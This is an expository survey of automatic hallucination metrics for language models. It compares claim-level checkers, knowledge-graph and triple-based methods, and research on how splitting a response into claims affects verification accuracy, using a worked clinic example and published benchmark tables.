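Song and colleagues ran separate human tests of extraction and verification. For extraction, three annotators compared VeriScore's and SAFE's claims for 120 texts and chose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the researchers skipped its relevance check to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of the trivial claims. It might also have removed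 good ones, since more than half of the claims it discarded in a separate check of five texts were relevant.

For verification, people judged 320 claims using the same search results that the automatic checker would receive. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 82% of the 50 claims that they all labelled, so the task was reasonably well defined. GPT-4o agreed best with the human verdicts among the off-the-shelf models tested. The human labels also showed how little the search results settled:

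| Human verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore puts contradicted claims in the same category as inconclusive ones because contradictions were so rare. An "unsupported" verdict therefore usually means that the search neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. Song and colleagues tried to resolve 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full web page confirmed one. Further searching on the other 12 produced only weak evidence against one. Subtracting VeriScore precision from one therefore gives a poor estimate of how much of a response is false.

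### Explanation, coverage and cost

Supporters of claim-level checking have an answer to all three complaints about hallucination metrics, but the original papers tested some of these answers more thoroughly than others.

A list of verdicts explains more than one label for the whole response because it shows an editor which claims failed. A tool that keeps its search results can also show the evidence. But the original tests measured agreement with human verdicts, not whether the list helped people find errors faster or more reliably. The advantage also shrinks when individual verdicts are wrong, or when "unsupported" can mean either that a date is false or that a search failed.

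There is weaker evidence that these metrics list all the content of a response. FActScore is meant to extract everything, and Min and colleagues judged InstructGPT's lists to be close to human ones. Their annotators split facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they often disagreed with how the program had divided the text. Those percentages don't measure how many facts the program left out. In VeriScore's test, people chose the better of two lists, which could still be incomplete. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) later introduced a way to measure coverage directly.

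Cost was the original reason for automating the checks. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies in their larger study by hand would have cost $26,000. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than human annotators. But the saving depends heavily on the models used. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 responses with OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 each, though these responses were longer than the biographies. They then trained small open models to do the same work.

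All of these comparisons are with human checking, so they don't address the complaint that claim-level metrics take too much computation compared with a single automatic verdict. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh et al., 2025) reports that VeriScore uses about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical response.

### Claim-level scores in OpenAI's system cards

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's safety tests, and OpenAI has used claim-level scores in several of them. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models, puts three measures side by side:

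| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The ranking of the last two models depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. The older reasoning model o3 had a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but more of its responses contained a major error. One likely reason is that o3 made about one more claim per response, which gave it more chances to be wrong. More of its errors may also have been major, and the per-response measure counts only those.

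The gap between claim-level and response-level results was wider in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If each claim has the same chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, then:

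share of responses with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(number of claims)

If a response makes ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If a new model reduces the error rate to 4% but makes twelve claims, that chance is 39%. Errors per claim have fallen by a fifth, but a user is almost as likely as before to receive a response with an error. Readers need the claim-level rate to judge how far to trust each statement, and the response-level rate if they plan to forward whole answers without checking them.

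OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August update, used both measures on three sets of difficult prompts. A language model with web access looked for factual errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets.

A month later, the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured whether a response contained any error and whether the model repeated the particular error that a user had reported. It used no claim-level rate. The second measure still concerns a single claim, but the grader already knows which claim to look for and doesn't need to list the others. Outsiders would struggle to assess the results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the card gave barely any details of OpenAI's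 internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

System cards also include tests where the choice of unit hardly matters, because the short answers usually contain only one claim. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, includes SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

### Checking long research reports

The choice of unit matters much more for "deep research" agents, which search many sources and write long reports with citations. Researchers still use the older claim-level tools for long answers, often with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, uses VeriScore, running on GPT-5, as its main metric. Wang, Du and colleagues still described splitting, searching and verifying as the method that long-form evaluation relies on in *ElementCheck* (August 2026), although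 they also criticised it.

Evaluations of research reports have adapted the method differently. *Nomad* (2026) uses a model to extract every specific, verifiable claim from a section of the report, along with its citations, and a judge then compares statements with web content. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its checking agent to concentrate on key statements, especially those about numbers, dates, events and people, rather than verify every sentence. The agent labels each statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown" and records the evidence and its reasoning. This gives a reader more explanation than a verdict alone, but leaves some of the report unchecked.

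The "Unknown" label separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the search could not settle, a distinction that VeriScore dropped. But a statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content counts as "Wrong". If the agent treated the first sentence of the clinic response as one statement, the correct opening year would earn no credit.

*CompareDR*, from November 2026, gives each claim two verdicts. One is based only on the source the report cited, and the other on all the evidence available. A report might correctly state that Harbour Clinic has 40 beds but cite a page that doesn't mention beds. That claim would fail only the check against the cited source, so an editor would know to replace the citation and keep the sentence. Either verdict can also be "partial", for instance when a source confirms that Ortiz runs the clinic but not when she started. Min and colleagues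 had divided sentences into atomic facts partly to avoid that label.

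## The case for turning the response into a graph

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) argues that short free-form claims, such as FActScore's atomic facts, are hard to define and often overlap. It instead writes each claim as a *triple* with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harbour Clinic, has, 40 beds). Drawing each triple as a line between its subject and object produces a *knowledge graph*, in which all the triples about Harbour Clinic meet at one point.

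Sansford and colleagues built GraphEval on the idea that representing the response as a graph could address all three limitations of hallucination metrics. Users can see from a flagged triple which statement failed. Listing every entity and relation should leave little of the response unchecked. The method should also need little computation, because an LLM reads only the response, once, and a small entailment model checks the triples against the source, which is usually much longer. FActScore and SAFE, by contrast, use an LLM to check each fact.

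### How GraphEval works

GraphEval starts by prompting an LLM once to find the entities in the response, work out which expressions refer to the same entity so that names can replace pronouns, and identify the relations between entities. The output is a list of triples, each made of three pieces of text.

An entailment model then compares each triple with the whole source and returns a probability of hallucination, *p*. A single high value is enough to fail the response:

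the response is inconsistent if max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) > 0.5

Here is how that might look for Harbour Clinic, with invented probabilities:

| | Subject | Relation | Object | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour Clinic | opened in | 2011 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Dr Lena Ortiz | has run Harbour Clinic since | 2016 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Harbour Clinic | has | 40 beds | 0.01 |
| 4 | Harbour Clinic | treated 9,200 patients in | 2023 | 0.03 |
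| 5 | Dr Lena Ortiz | doubled | the staff | 0.88 |

GraphEval would label the response inconsistent and return triples 2 and 5. Because it uses the maximum inconsistency score across triples, rather than an average like SummaC, good results can't offset a bad one. However, each extra triple adds another chance of a false alarm.

The table has no entry for the claim that the clinic treated 9,200 patients *because* Ortiz doubled the staff. "Because" connects triple 4 to triple 5, but a triple can only connect two entities. The omission doesn't change the verdict here, since the response fails anyway. But if the source mentioned the doubled staff and the response gave the right year, every triple would pass even though the response had invented the explanation for the number of patients.

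An extractor could keep the causal claim by treating an event as an entity, as in (Dr Lena Ortiz's doubling of the staff, led Harbour Clinic to treat, 9,200 patients in 2023). Some instructions in GraphEval's prompt favour this and others discourage it. The model must include all the information and must not split related information into separate triples, because "this could change the meaning". But entities should be "basic and simple", like the subjects of Wikipedia pages, and the model must discard any triple that doesn't read as a sentence. None of the prompt's four worked examples contains a cause, a condition or a negation. Whether the output keeps "because" therefore depends on the model and partly on chance, since Sansford and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 2 at a setting that lets its output vary between runs.

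### Does it make the verdict more accurate?

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on three sets of news summaries that people had labelled for consistency. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote about the same 100 articles. QAGS-C has 235 summaries and QAGS-X has 239. The researchers ran three entailment models on each set, first on whole summaries and then on triples. The balanced accuracies, in per cent, were:

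| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain was 6.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. That average weights each dataset by its size, so SummEval supplies 77% of it. If the three datasets counted equally, the gain would be 4.8 points. The choice of entailment model mattered about as much as the triples. TrueTeacher on whole summaries beat both other models with triples on all three datasets. But TrueTeacher needs 45.5 GB of memory and HHEM less than 1 GB, so triples could still be worthwhile for a developer with modest hardware.

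The method brought almost no gain on QAGS-X. Sansford and colleagues suggest that an 18-word summary rarely contains several facts to separate, and that extraction may lose the finer details of a short sentence. They expect the method to do best on very long outputs. Their experiment can't confirm this, because even the SummEval summaries average 63 words, about twice the length of the Harbour Clinic response.

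A later comparison in *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the length explanation mixed support. GraphEval averaged 65.1% across seven datasets, compared with 68.1% for MiniCheck, the small checker that leaves sentences whole. GraphEval trailed on all three medical datasets, whose claims average 12 to 14 words. On one set of news summaries averaging 55 words, it scored 69.5% to MiniCheck's 63.7%, and narrowly outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on SummEval, where the summaries are slightly longer, MiniCheck led by 5 points.

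It is also unclear how much of GraphEval's gain comes from the graph. The method checks each triple separately, without using the links between them, and Chen and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the overall structure. The gain might come from giving the entailment model shorter texts, but Sansford and colleagues did not test this by comparing triples with sentences.

Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, tried something close to that comparison on SummEval by splitting each summary into sentences, resolving the pronouns, and checking every sentence separately. This method scored 67%, or 70% when each sentence was checked with its neighbours. Agrawal took the figures for HHEM alone (66%) and GraphEval (71.5%) from the original paper instead of rerunning them, so a difference of a point or two means little. Still, checking sentences with some context gave most of GraphEval's improvement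 over HHEM alone, without any triples.

### The promises that the experiment did not test

Besides leaving cost and coverage unmeasured, Sansford and colleagues did not test whether the flagged triples helped anyone.

Chen and colleagues later reported the time and cost of running GraphEval and GPT-4 on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. GraphEval averaged nine model calls and 0.51 seconds per example, and the whole test cost less than a dollar. GPT-4 took 7.1 seconds per example and cost $18.60 in total. GraphEval's time looks too short to include the LLM call that writes the triples, because the extractors that Hu and colleagues timed took between 1.7 and 8.7 seconds per item.

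The editor can see from a flagged triple that (Dr Lena Ortiz, has run Harbour Clinic since, 2016) is suspect, but the triple does not come with the source sentence about 2019. Agrawal objects that GraphEval's users have to search a long source by hand to see why a triple failed.

### Correcting a response through its triples

GraphCorrect, from the same paper as GraphEval, uses the flagged triples to repair the response. An LLM first corrects each triple using the source, so 2016 becomes 2019. A second call is given the old triple, the new triple and the response, and replaces only that piece of information. The source and the full response never appear in the same call, which Sansford and colleagues argue protects the response from gaining or losing other content.

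On SummEval and QAGS-C, GraphCorrect appeared to fix between 53.7% and 59.8% of the hallucinations, depending on the entailment model and dataset, while a direct prompt to correct the summary appeared to fix between 38.5% and 53.1%. On the short QAGS-X summaries, the direct prompt did better with two of the three entailment models. GraphCorrect changed less of the text. With HHEM on SummEval, its corrected summaries had a ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.915 with the originals, against 0.827 for the direct prompt.

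The same metric found the hallucinations and judged the corrections, so some hallucinations that appeared corrected may not have been. Sansford and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the results "believed corrected hallucinations" and saying that people should assess the corrections instead. If extraction lost the claim about "because", GraphCorrect would leave it in the text, and the second check could easily miss it again. A false alarm could lead GraphCorrect to change a correct number of beds to something else that passes the entailment check. The claim that staff doubled would also be hard to correct, because the prompt requires a corrected triple with all three parts filled in, and the source has no correct version of a claim it never mentions.

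Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, ran a test with an outside standard. Their method needs no source, because it applies SelfCheckGPT's comparison of repeated responses to triples instead of sentences. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to correct biographies that GPT-3 had written, giving it no hints, a list of suspect sentences, or a list of suspect triples. Another GPT-4o call compared every corrected sentence with the person's real Wikipedia biography:

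| Hints | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 74% |
| Suspect sentences | 25% | 70% |
| Suspect triples | 31% | 64% |

GPT-4o declined to correct the remaining sentences. Triples helped more than sentences, which supports the idea behind GraphCorrect. But the two lists came from different detectors, so unit size was not the only difference. Sawczyn and colleagues also chose both detectors' thresholds on the test data. Even with triples as hints, nearly two thirds of the sentences were still wrong, probably because GPT-4o had to correct them from memory. The experiment also measured how useful triples are to a model, not to a human editor.

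### What three parts cannot hold

Many ordinary statements involve more than two things, such as the person, clinic and year in "Ortiz has run the clinic since 2016". The table above puts the clinic inside the relation, so the graph has no line between Ortiz and the clinic. Splitting the statement into (Dr Lena Ortiz, runs, Harbour Clinic) and (Dr Lena Ortiz, started in, 2016) restores the line but no longer specifies what she started. Hu and colleagues concede that triples can be "overly restrictive". Their example is (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

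GraphEval allows any text in a relation. One example in its prompt links Italy to China with the relation "had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than", which loses no information. But a triple like this is really a sentence split into three parts, and the more an extractor packs into the relation, the more it loses the clear boundaries that made triples attractive.

An extractor can easily drop conditions. From "Harbour Clinic will add ten beds if the council approves the money", it might produce (Harbour Clinic, will add, ten beds), which presents the new beds as certain. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, saw a related problem in legal documents. Their graph method separated faithful answers from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of about 0.94 on standard contracts, but only 0.85 on contracts with convoluted clauses. Complex phrasing and stacked conditions sometimes caused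 the extractor to miss entities.

Negation is hard to represent precisely. "Dr Ortiz did not open Harbour Clinic" might mean that somebody else opened it, that she opened a different clinic, or that she took it over after it opened. *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements* (2026), which concerns formal systems of knowledge, argues that the classical triple cannot distinguish the different ways of negating a triple and its elements, and proposes an extended form that can. For a hallucination metric, which passes text to an entailment model, the more immediate danger is that extraction drops the "not" and the metric checks the opposite of what the response claimed.

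Better extractors lose less of the text's information. Chen and colleagues compared four models on a document about a cancelled exam. Llama 8B, the smallest, left out the day and the reason for the cancellation, and their checker then reached the wrong verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 worded their triples differently but kept the details that mattered. Sansford and colleagues had predicted that GraphEval would improve as extraction did, and the extractors of 2026 are much stronger than Claude 2.

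Hu and colleagues measured how much goes missing. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each extracted triple was faithful to the response and add any missing claims. People repeated the exercise on 30 samples:

| Extractor | Recall, human check of 30 samples | Recall, main automatic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| Claude 2 | 94.5% | 86.6% |
| Mixtral | 85.5% | 80.2% |

Recall here is the share of claims that the extractor found. Claude 2, the model in GraphEval's experiments, missed 5% to 13% of claims, although GraphEval used a different prompt. The true share could be higher if the judge looked only for claims that fit into a triple.

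*KGGen* (2025) introduced a test that depends less on the triple format. An LLM lists 15 facts from each of 100 articles as plain statements, and the test checks whether a graph extracted from the article captures them. A version for model responses would measure how much of a response the graph covers, a figure GraphEval does not provide, and could deliberately include causes, conditions and negations among the facts.

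### RefChecker and the third label

GraphEval doesn't distinguish between a triple that the source contradicts and one that the source doesn't mention. RefChecker, built by Hu and colleagues, uses an extractor to turn the response into triples and a checker to label each triple with one of the standard entailment classes, Entailment, Contradiction or Neutral. From these labels, an editor of the clinic response would know to correct the date and to look for another source on the staffing.

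Six language specialists labelled about 11,000 triples from 2,100 responses by seven models. Of these triples, 23% had two annotators, who agreed on 95% of them. Contradictions made up 25% of claims when the models answered from memory, 13% when they had retrieved web documents that might be irrelevant, and 6% when they had a clean source text.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether triples were a better unit than the alternatives. They divided the same responses in four ways, ran seven checkers on the pieces, and combined the results into one label for each response. They scored these labels by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels. Sentences scored 5 points higher than whole responses on average. Short free-form claims like FActScore's scored 3.5 points lower than sentences. Triples scored highest, about 10 points above whole responses.

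This is better evidence for the triple format than GraphEval's experiment, because it compares triples with other ways of splitting. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result for free-form claims partly to overlap. However, their comparison favours triples, because the annotators labelled triples rather than whole responses. If extraction dropped an error, the error would also be missing from the reference labels, and a checker that caught it by reading the full response would appear wrong. This bias probably also contributed to RefChecker's lead over FActScore and two other methods in matching the human hallucination rates.

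The third label, Neutral, is also difficult to assign. Claude 2 had an F1 below 20% on Neutral triples. It tended to mark them as contradictions because it relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference.

### Matching one graph against another

Agrawal's GraphEval+ addresses the complaint that GraphEval shows no evidence. It extracts triples from the source as well as the response. For each response triple, it finds the source triples with the most similar meaning, and HHEM compares the response triple with only those. An interactive display shows each response claim, coloured green, orange or red, beside the closest source claims. For example, an editor could see (Dr Lena Ortiz, has run Harbour Clinic since, 2016) connected to the source triple that gives the year as 2019.

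GraphEval+ reached a balanced accuracy of 53% on SummEval, close to chance and well below GraphEval's 71.5%. It took about eight hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the sentence-based method. Agrawal thinks one likely cause of the low accuracy is that GraphEval+ counted any failure to extract triples as a hallucination. A different rule for failures might raise the score, but the design has another weakness. Extraction can miss a hallucination in the response, and it can also drop facts from the source, so that a correct claim about the 40 beds, for example, would have nothing to match. GraphEval avoids this second kind of error by leaving the source as text.

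HalluGraph, the system of Noël and colleagues, also matches two graphs and got much better results. It computes two quantities:

entity grounding = response entities found in the source or question ÷ all response entities

relation preservation = response relations matched in the source or question ÷ all response relations

The final score is a weighted average of entity grounding and relation preservation, with a weight of about 0.7 on entity grounding. Suppose the extractor finds seven entities in the clinic response: the clinic, Ortiz, the bed count, the patient count and three years. Only 2016 is missing from the source, so entity grounding is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. If three of the five relations match, relation preservation is 0.6, and the final score is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. The user can see which entity or relation had no match.

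On questions about contracts, HalluGraph's AUROC was 0.94, barely above the 0.92 of an ordinary entailment model, but on questions about court opinions it led by 0.84 to 0.69. Most of the benefit came from matching names and numbers. Across the legal tests, entity grounding alone scored 0.87, relation preservation alone 0.65, and the two together 0.89. Noël and colleagues had created many of the hallucinations by replacing one company name with another, the kind of error that entity matching catches best. If a response claimed that the clinic opened in 2019 and that Ortiz has run it since 2011, entity matching would miss the error because both years are in the source, and only the weaker relation check could catch it.

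The method also needs enough entities in the text. On TruthfulQA, where the texts averaged 85 words and about six entities, more than 70% of the graphs were empty or nearly empty, and the AUROC fell to 0.42, below chance.

Noël and colleagues prove that a response gets full marks on both measures if its graph fits entirely inside the combined graph of the source and question. They call such a response "provably grounded". The proof applies only to what the extractor put into the graphs, so the response could still contain a false causal claim that the extractor left out.

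### Keeping the text beside the graph

One way to limit the damage from extraction is to give the checker the original text as well. *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did this before LLMs were common in the field. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and the roles they play. In the paper's main example, a news article reports that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, and a summary claims that Trump has said he will fire him. The words are similar, but the summary's graph has no "consider" concept.

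FactGraph selects the five source sentences most similar to the summary sentence and converts them all into graphs. One neural network encodes the graphs, another encodes the texts, and a classifier uses both to decide whether the summary sentence is factual. Ribeiro and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed:

| Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graphs only | 77.7% |
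| Text only | 88.4% |
| Graphs and text | 91.2% |

Adding the graphs to the text raised the score by 2.8 points, and a variant that labels each connection in the summary's graph can also show where an error is. But the graphs alone were a poor substitute for the text. Ribeiro and colleagues note that AMR drops verb tense, for example, and that the full document contains more information than the graphs of five sentences. The main parser took about 22 minutes on four GPUs to process 1,000 examples, while an older method based on grammatical links needed just over two minutes to prepare its input.

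Chen and colleagues' GraphCheck brings this design to LLMs. An LLM extracts triples from the claim and the source to form two graphs. A graph neural network turns each graph into a set of numbers, updating each entity's representation with information from its neighbours. An LLM then takes those numbers and the full texts as input and gives one verdict. Unlike GraphEval, GraphCheck uses the connections between triples, so it could in principle follow a chain of facts across a document. Chen and colleagues trained only the graph network, on MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic examples.

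| Checker | Average balanced accuracy, seven datasets |
|---|---|
| GraphEval | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 65.3% |
| MiniCheck | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% |
| GraphCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.6% |

Adding graphs raised Llama's accuracy by 5.8 points on average. Some of the gain may come from training on fact-checking examples rather than from the graphs, since Llama alone had no such training. The largest gain was on short summaries of long news articles, from 60.1% to 72.9%. On PubHealth, where the sources average 77 words, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest the graph interfered with a model that could already read the short text well.

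Chen and colleagues present GraphCheck as a method for long texts, but the length is mostly in the sources, which average up to 500 words. GraphCheck did worse than GraphEval on the two datasets whose claims average more than 50 words. The researchers attribute this to longer claims containing more details, some of which extraction loses. They also advertise a single model call per check, compared with nine for GraphEval, but that count appears to leave out the calls that build the two graphs.

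*Zero-Resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-Based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar network to cases with no source. Fang and colleagues argue that comparing facts one at a time overlooks how the facts depend on each other. Their method links the triples from each sampled response before comparing them, and also has an LLM reconstruct the triples to guard against omissions. They report better results than every method they compared it with. Sawczyn and colleagues excluded it from their own comparison because its developers had tuned six settings directly on the test data.

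## Does splitting a response make the verdict more accurate?

Small units are easier to check than large ones. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about financial documents, justifies splitting by arguing that an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the model tended to accept an unsplit statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

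But splitting can also lose words that matter, such as the "because" in the clinic response, and every extra verdict is another chance to make a mistake. Experimental results are mixed. GraphEval gained 6.2 points of balanced accuracy by checking triples, while in *MiniCheck* splitting sentences into facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

### The same text, split and unsplit

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) investigates why the results conflict, using four datasets. WiCE (from Wikipedia) and ClaimDecomp (political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact) contain single claims averaging about 35 tokens. The other two contain chatbot responses. FELM has 184 ChatGPT answers averaging 67 tokens, and BingChat has 396 answers averaging 352.

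GPT-4o-mini split each text using the prompt from FActScore, VeriScore or WiCE, whose creators also wrote a splitting prompt. A search then retrieved evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia for WiCE and from Google for the other datasets. One of three checkers scored each claim from 0 to 1: AlignScore, an older consistency model; a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck; or GPT-4o-mini. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight, and passed any text that scored above 0.5. For comparison, they ran the same search and checker on the unsplit text. The balanced accuracies, in per cent, were:

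| Dataset | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
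| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting responses made AlignScore, the weakest checker, more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it helped MiniCheck in only 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in only 3 of 9. FActScore's prompt, which produced the most claims, made MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini less accurate on every dataset where the researchers tested them with it.

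Many of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 184 responses, the standard error of a FELM score is about 3.4 points, which is more than GPT-4o-mini's two-point gain with VeriScore's prompt. Its seven-point loss with FActScore's prompt is less likely to be due to chance.

In the experiment, splitting the response also changed the search queries. A whole 352-token answer makes a poor Google query, so some of the gains may have come from better evidence rather than from checking shorter text. When the metric already has the source, as in the clinic example, splitting cannot improve the evidence.

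### A shift in strictness

The BingChat results look like small changes around 50%, but the recall figures behind them reveal much larger ones. These counts follow from the reported recall and balanced accuracy:

| Checker | Text checked | Supported responses passed | Unsupported responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole response | 174 of 208 | 48 of 188 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FActScore claims | 35 of 208 | 155 of 188 |
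| MiniCheck | Whole response | 48 of 208 | 153 of 188 |
| MiniCheck | FActScore claims | 181 of 208 | 27 of 188 |

Splitting responses into claims turned GPT-4o-mini from a lenient checker into a severe one and MiniCheck from a severe checker into a lenient one, but neither became better at telling good responses from bad ones. MiniCheck probably became more lenient because it compared the text with each search result separately and kept the highest score. A single result will rarely support a whole long answer, but one of ten may well support a short claim. GPT-4o-mini judged 58 claims per response on average, so it had many more chances to give a low score.

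A fixed threshold of 0.5 therefore makes the comparison unfair. A developer could make either checker stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold, without splitting the response.

### How much splitting is enough?

Hu, Long and Wang explain the mixed results as a trade-off:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(claim) × (1 − E)

A is the checker's accuracy on a text of that complexity, e is the chance of an error from a single search, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of claims right, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker gets 85% and 90% right, splitting lowers its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.5%, because it had less to gain from simpler text.

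The researchers did not measure e or E, so the formula could be made to fit almost any result afterwards. They did test its prediction that splitting helps more with longer texts. They joined sentences from BingChat answers into 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences, and had GPT-4o split each into a set number of claims. F1, which here measures how well the system identified supported passages, changed as follows:

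| Passage length | Unsplit | Best split | Nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 0.94 | 0.93 (two claims) | 0.85 |
| 5 sentences | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four claims) | 0.79 |
| 9 sentences | 0.62 | 0.73 (six claims) | 0.62 |

Splitting a nine-sentence passage into nine claims was no better than leaving it whole. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. This favours splitting long responses into fairly large pieces, whereas FActScore's prompt often divides a single sentence into four or more claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, similarly found that checkers did not perform best on claims of the size FActScore's prompt produces. They trained a small model to choose a size that suits the checker.

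### What goes wrong in the split

Hu, Long and Wang looked through cases where the checker was right about the unsplit text and wrong after splitting, and found four kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted context | A sentence said that France cancelled visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The claims kept the cancellations and lost the reason. |
| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" no longer identified the bacterium. |
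| Too much splitting | One list of claims included "I am an AI language model." |
| Changed meaning | A sentence falsely said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank. The claims said that they did not. |

The last error is especially harmful to a hallucination metric, because a checker that correctly accepts the new claims will pass a false sentence. FActScore's prompt more often split too much, and VeriScore's more often left out context. The researchers looked only at cases where splitting did harm, so their examples don't show how often it helped.

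They then asked a model to find such errors and rewrite the claims. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method on FELM from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit text. The model could also leave a text whole, so some of the improvement may have come from splitting less.

The choice of splitting method can change a score even when nobody knows which score is right. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical structure, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil." GPT-4 ranked third among the 12 models with that method and first with all the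 others.

The methods that only prompted a language model agreed much more closely, with scores from 33.0% to 35.3%. Two of them averaged 33.0%, although one produced 20 claims per biography and the other 44, so the average score can stay the same even when the number of claims more than doubles. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, which would catch the World Bank error.

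### Claims without their context

A claim can be grammatical and clear but still mean something different outside the response. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles, in which Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations." A search could then find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare or AI, and the checker might mark the claim false, even though that evidence does not contradict the sentence about the podcast.

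Readers may not notice from a claim alone that it lacks context. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose writing a second version with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on each version separately, and comparing the verdicts. The missing context matters if the verdicts differ. It can also matter when they agree, if the search for the shorter claim found evidence about someone else.

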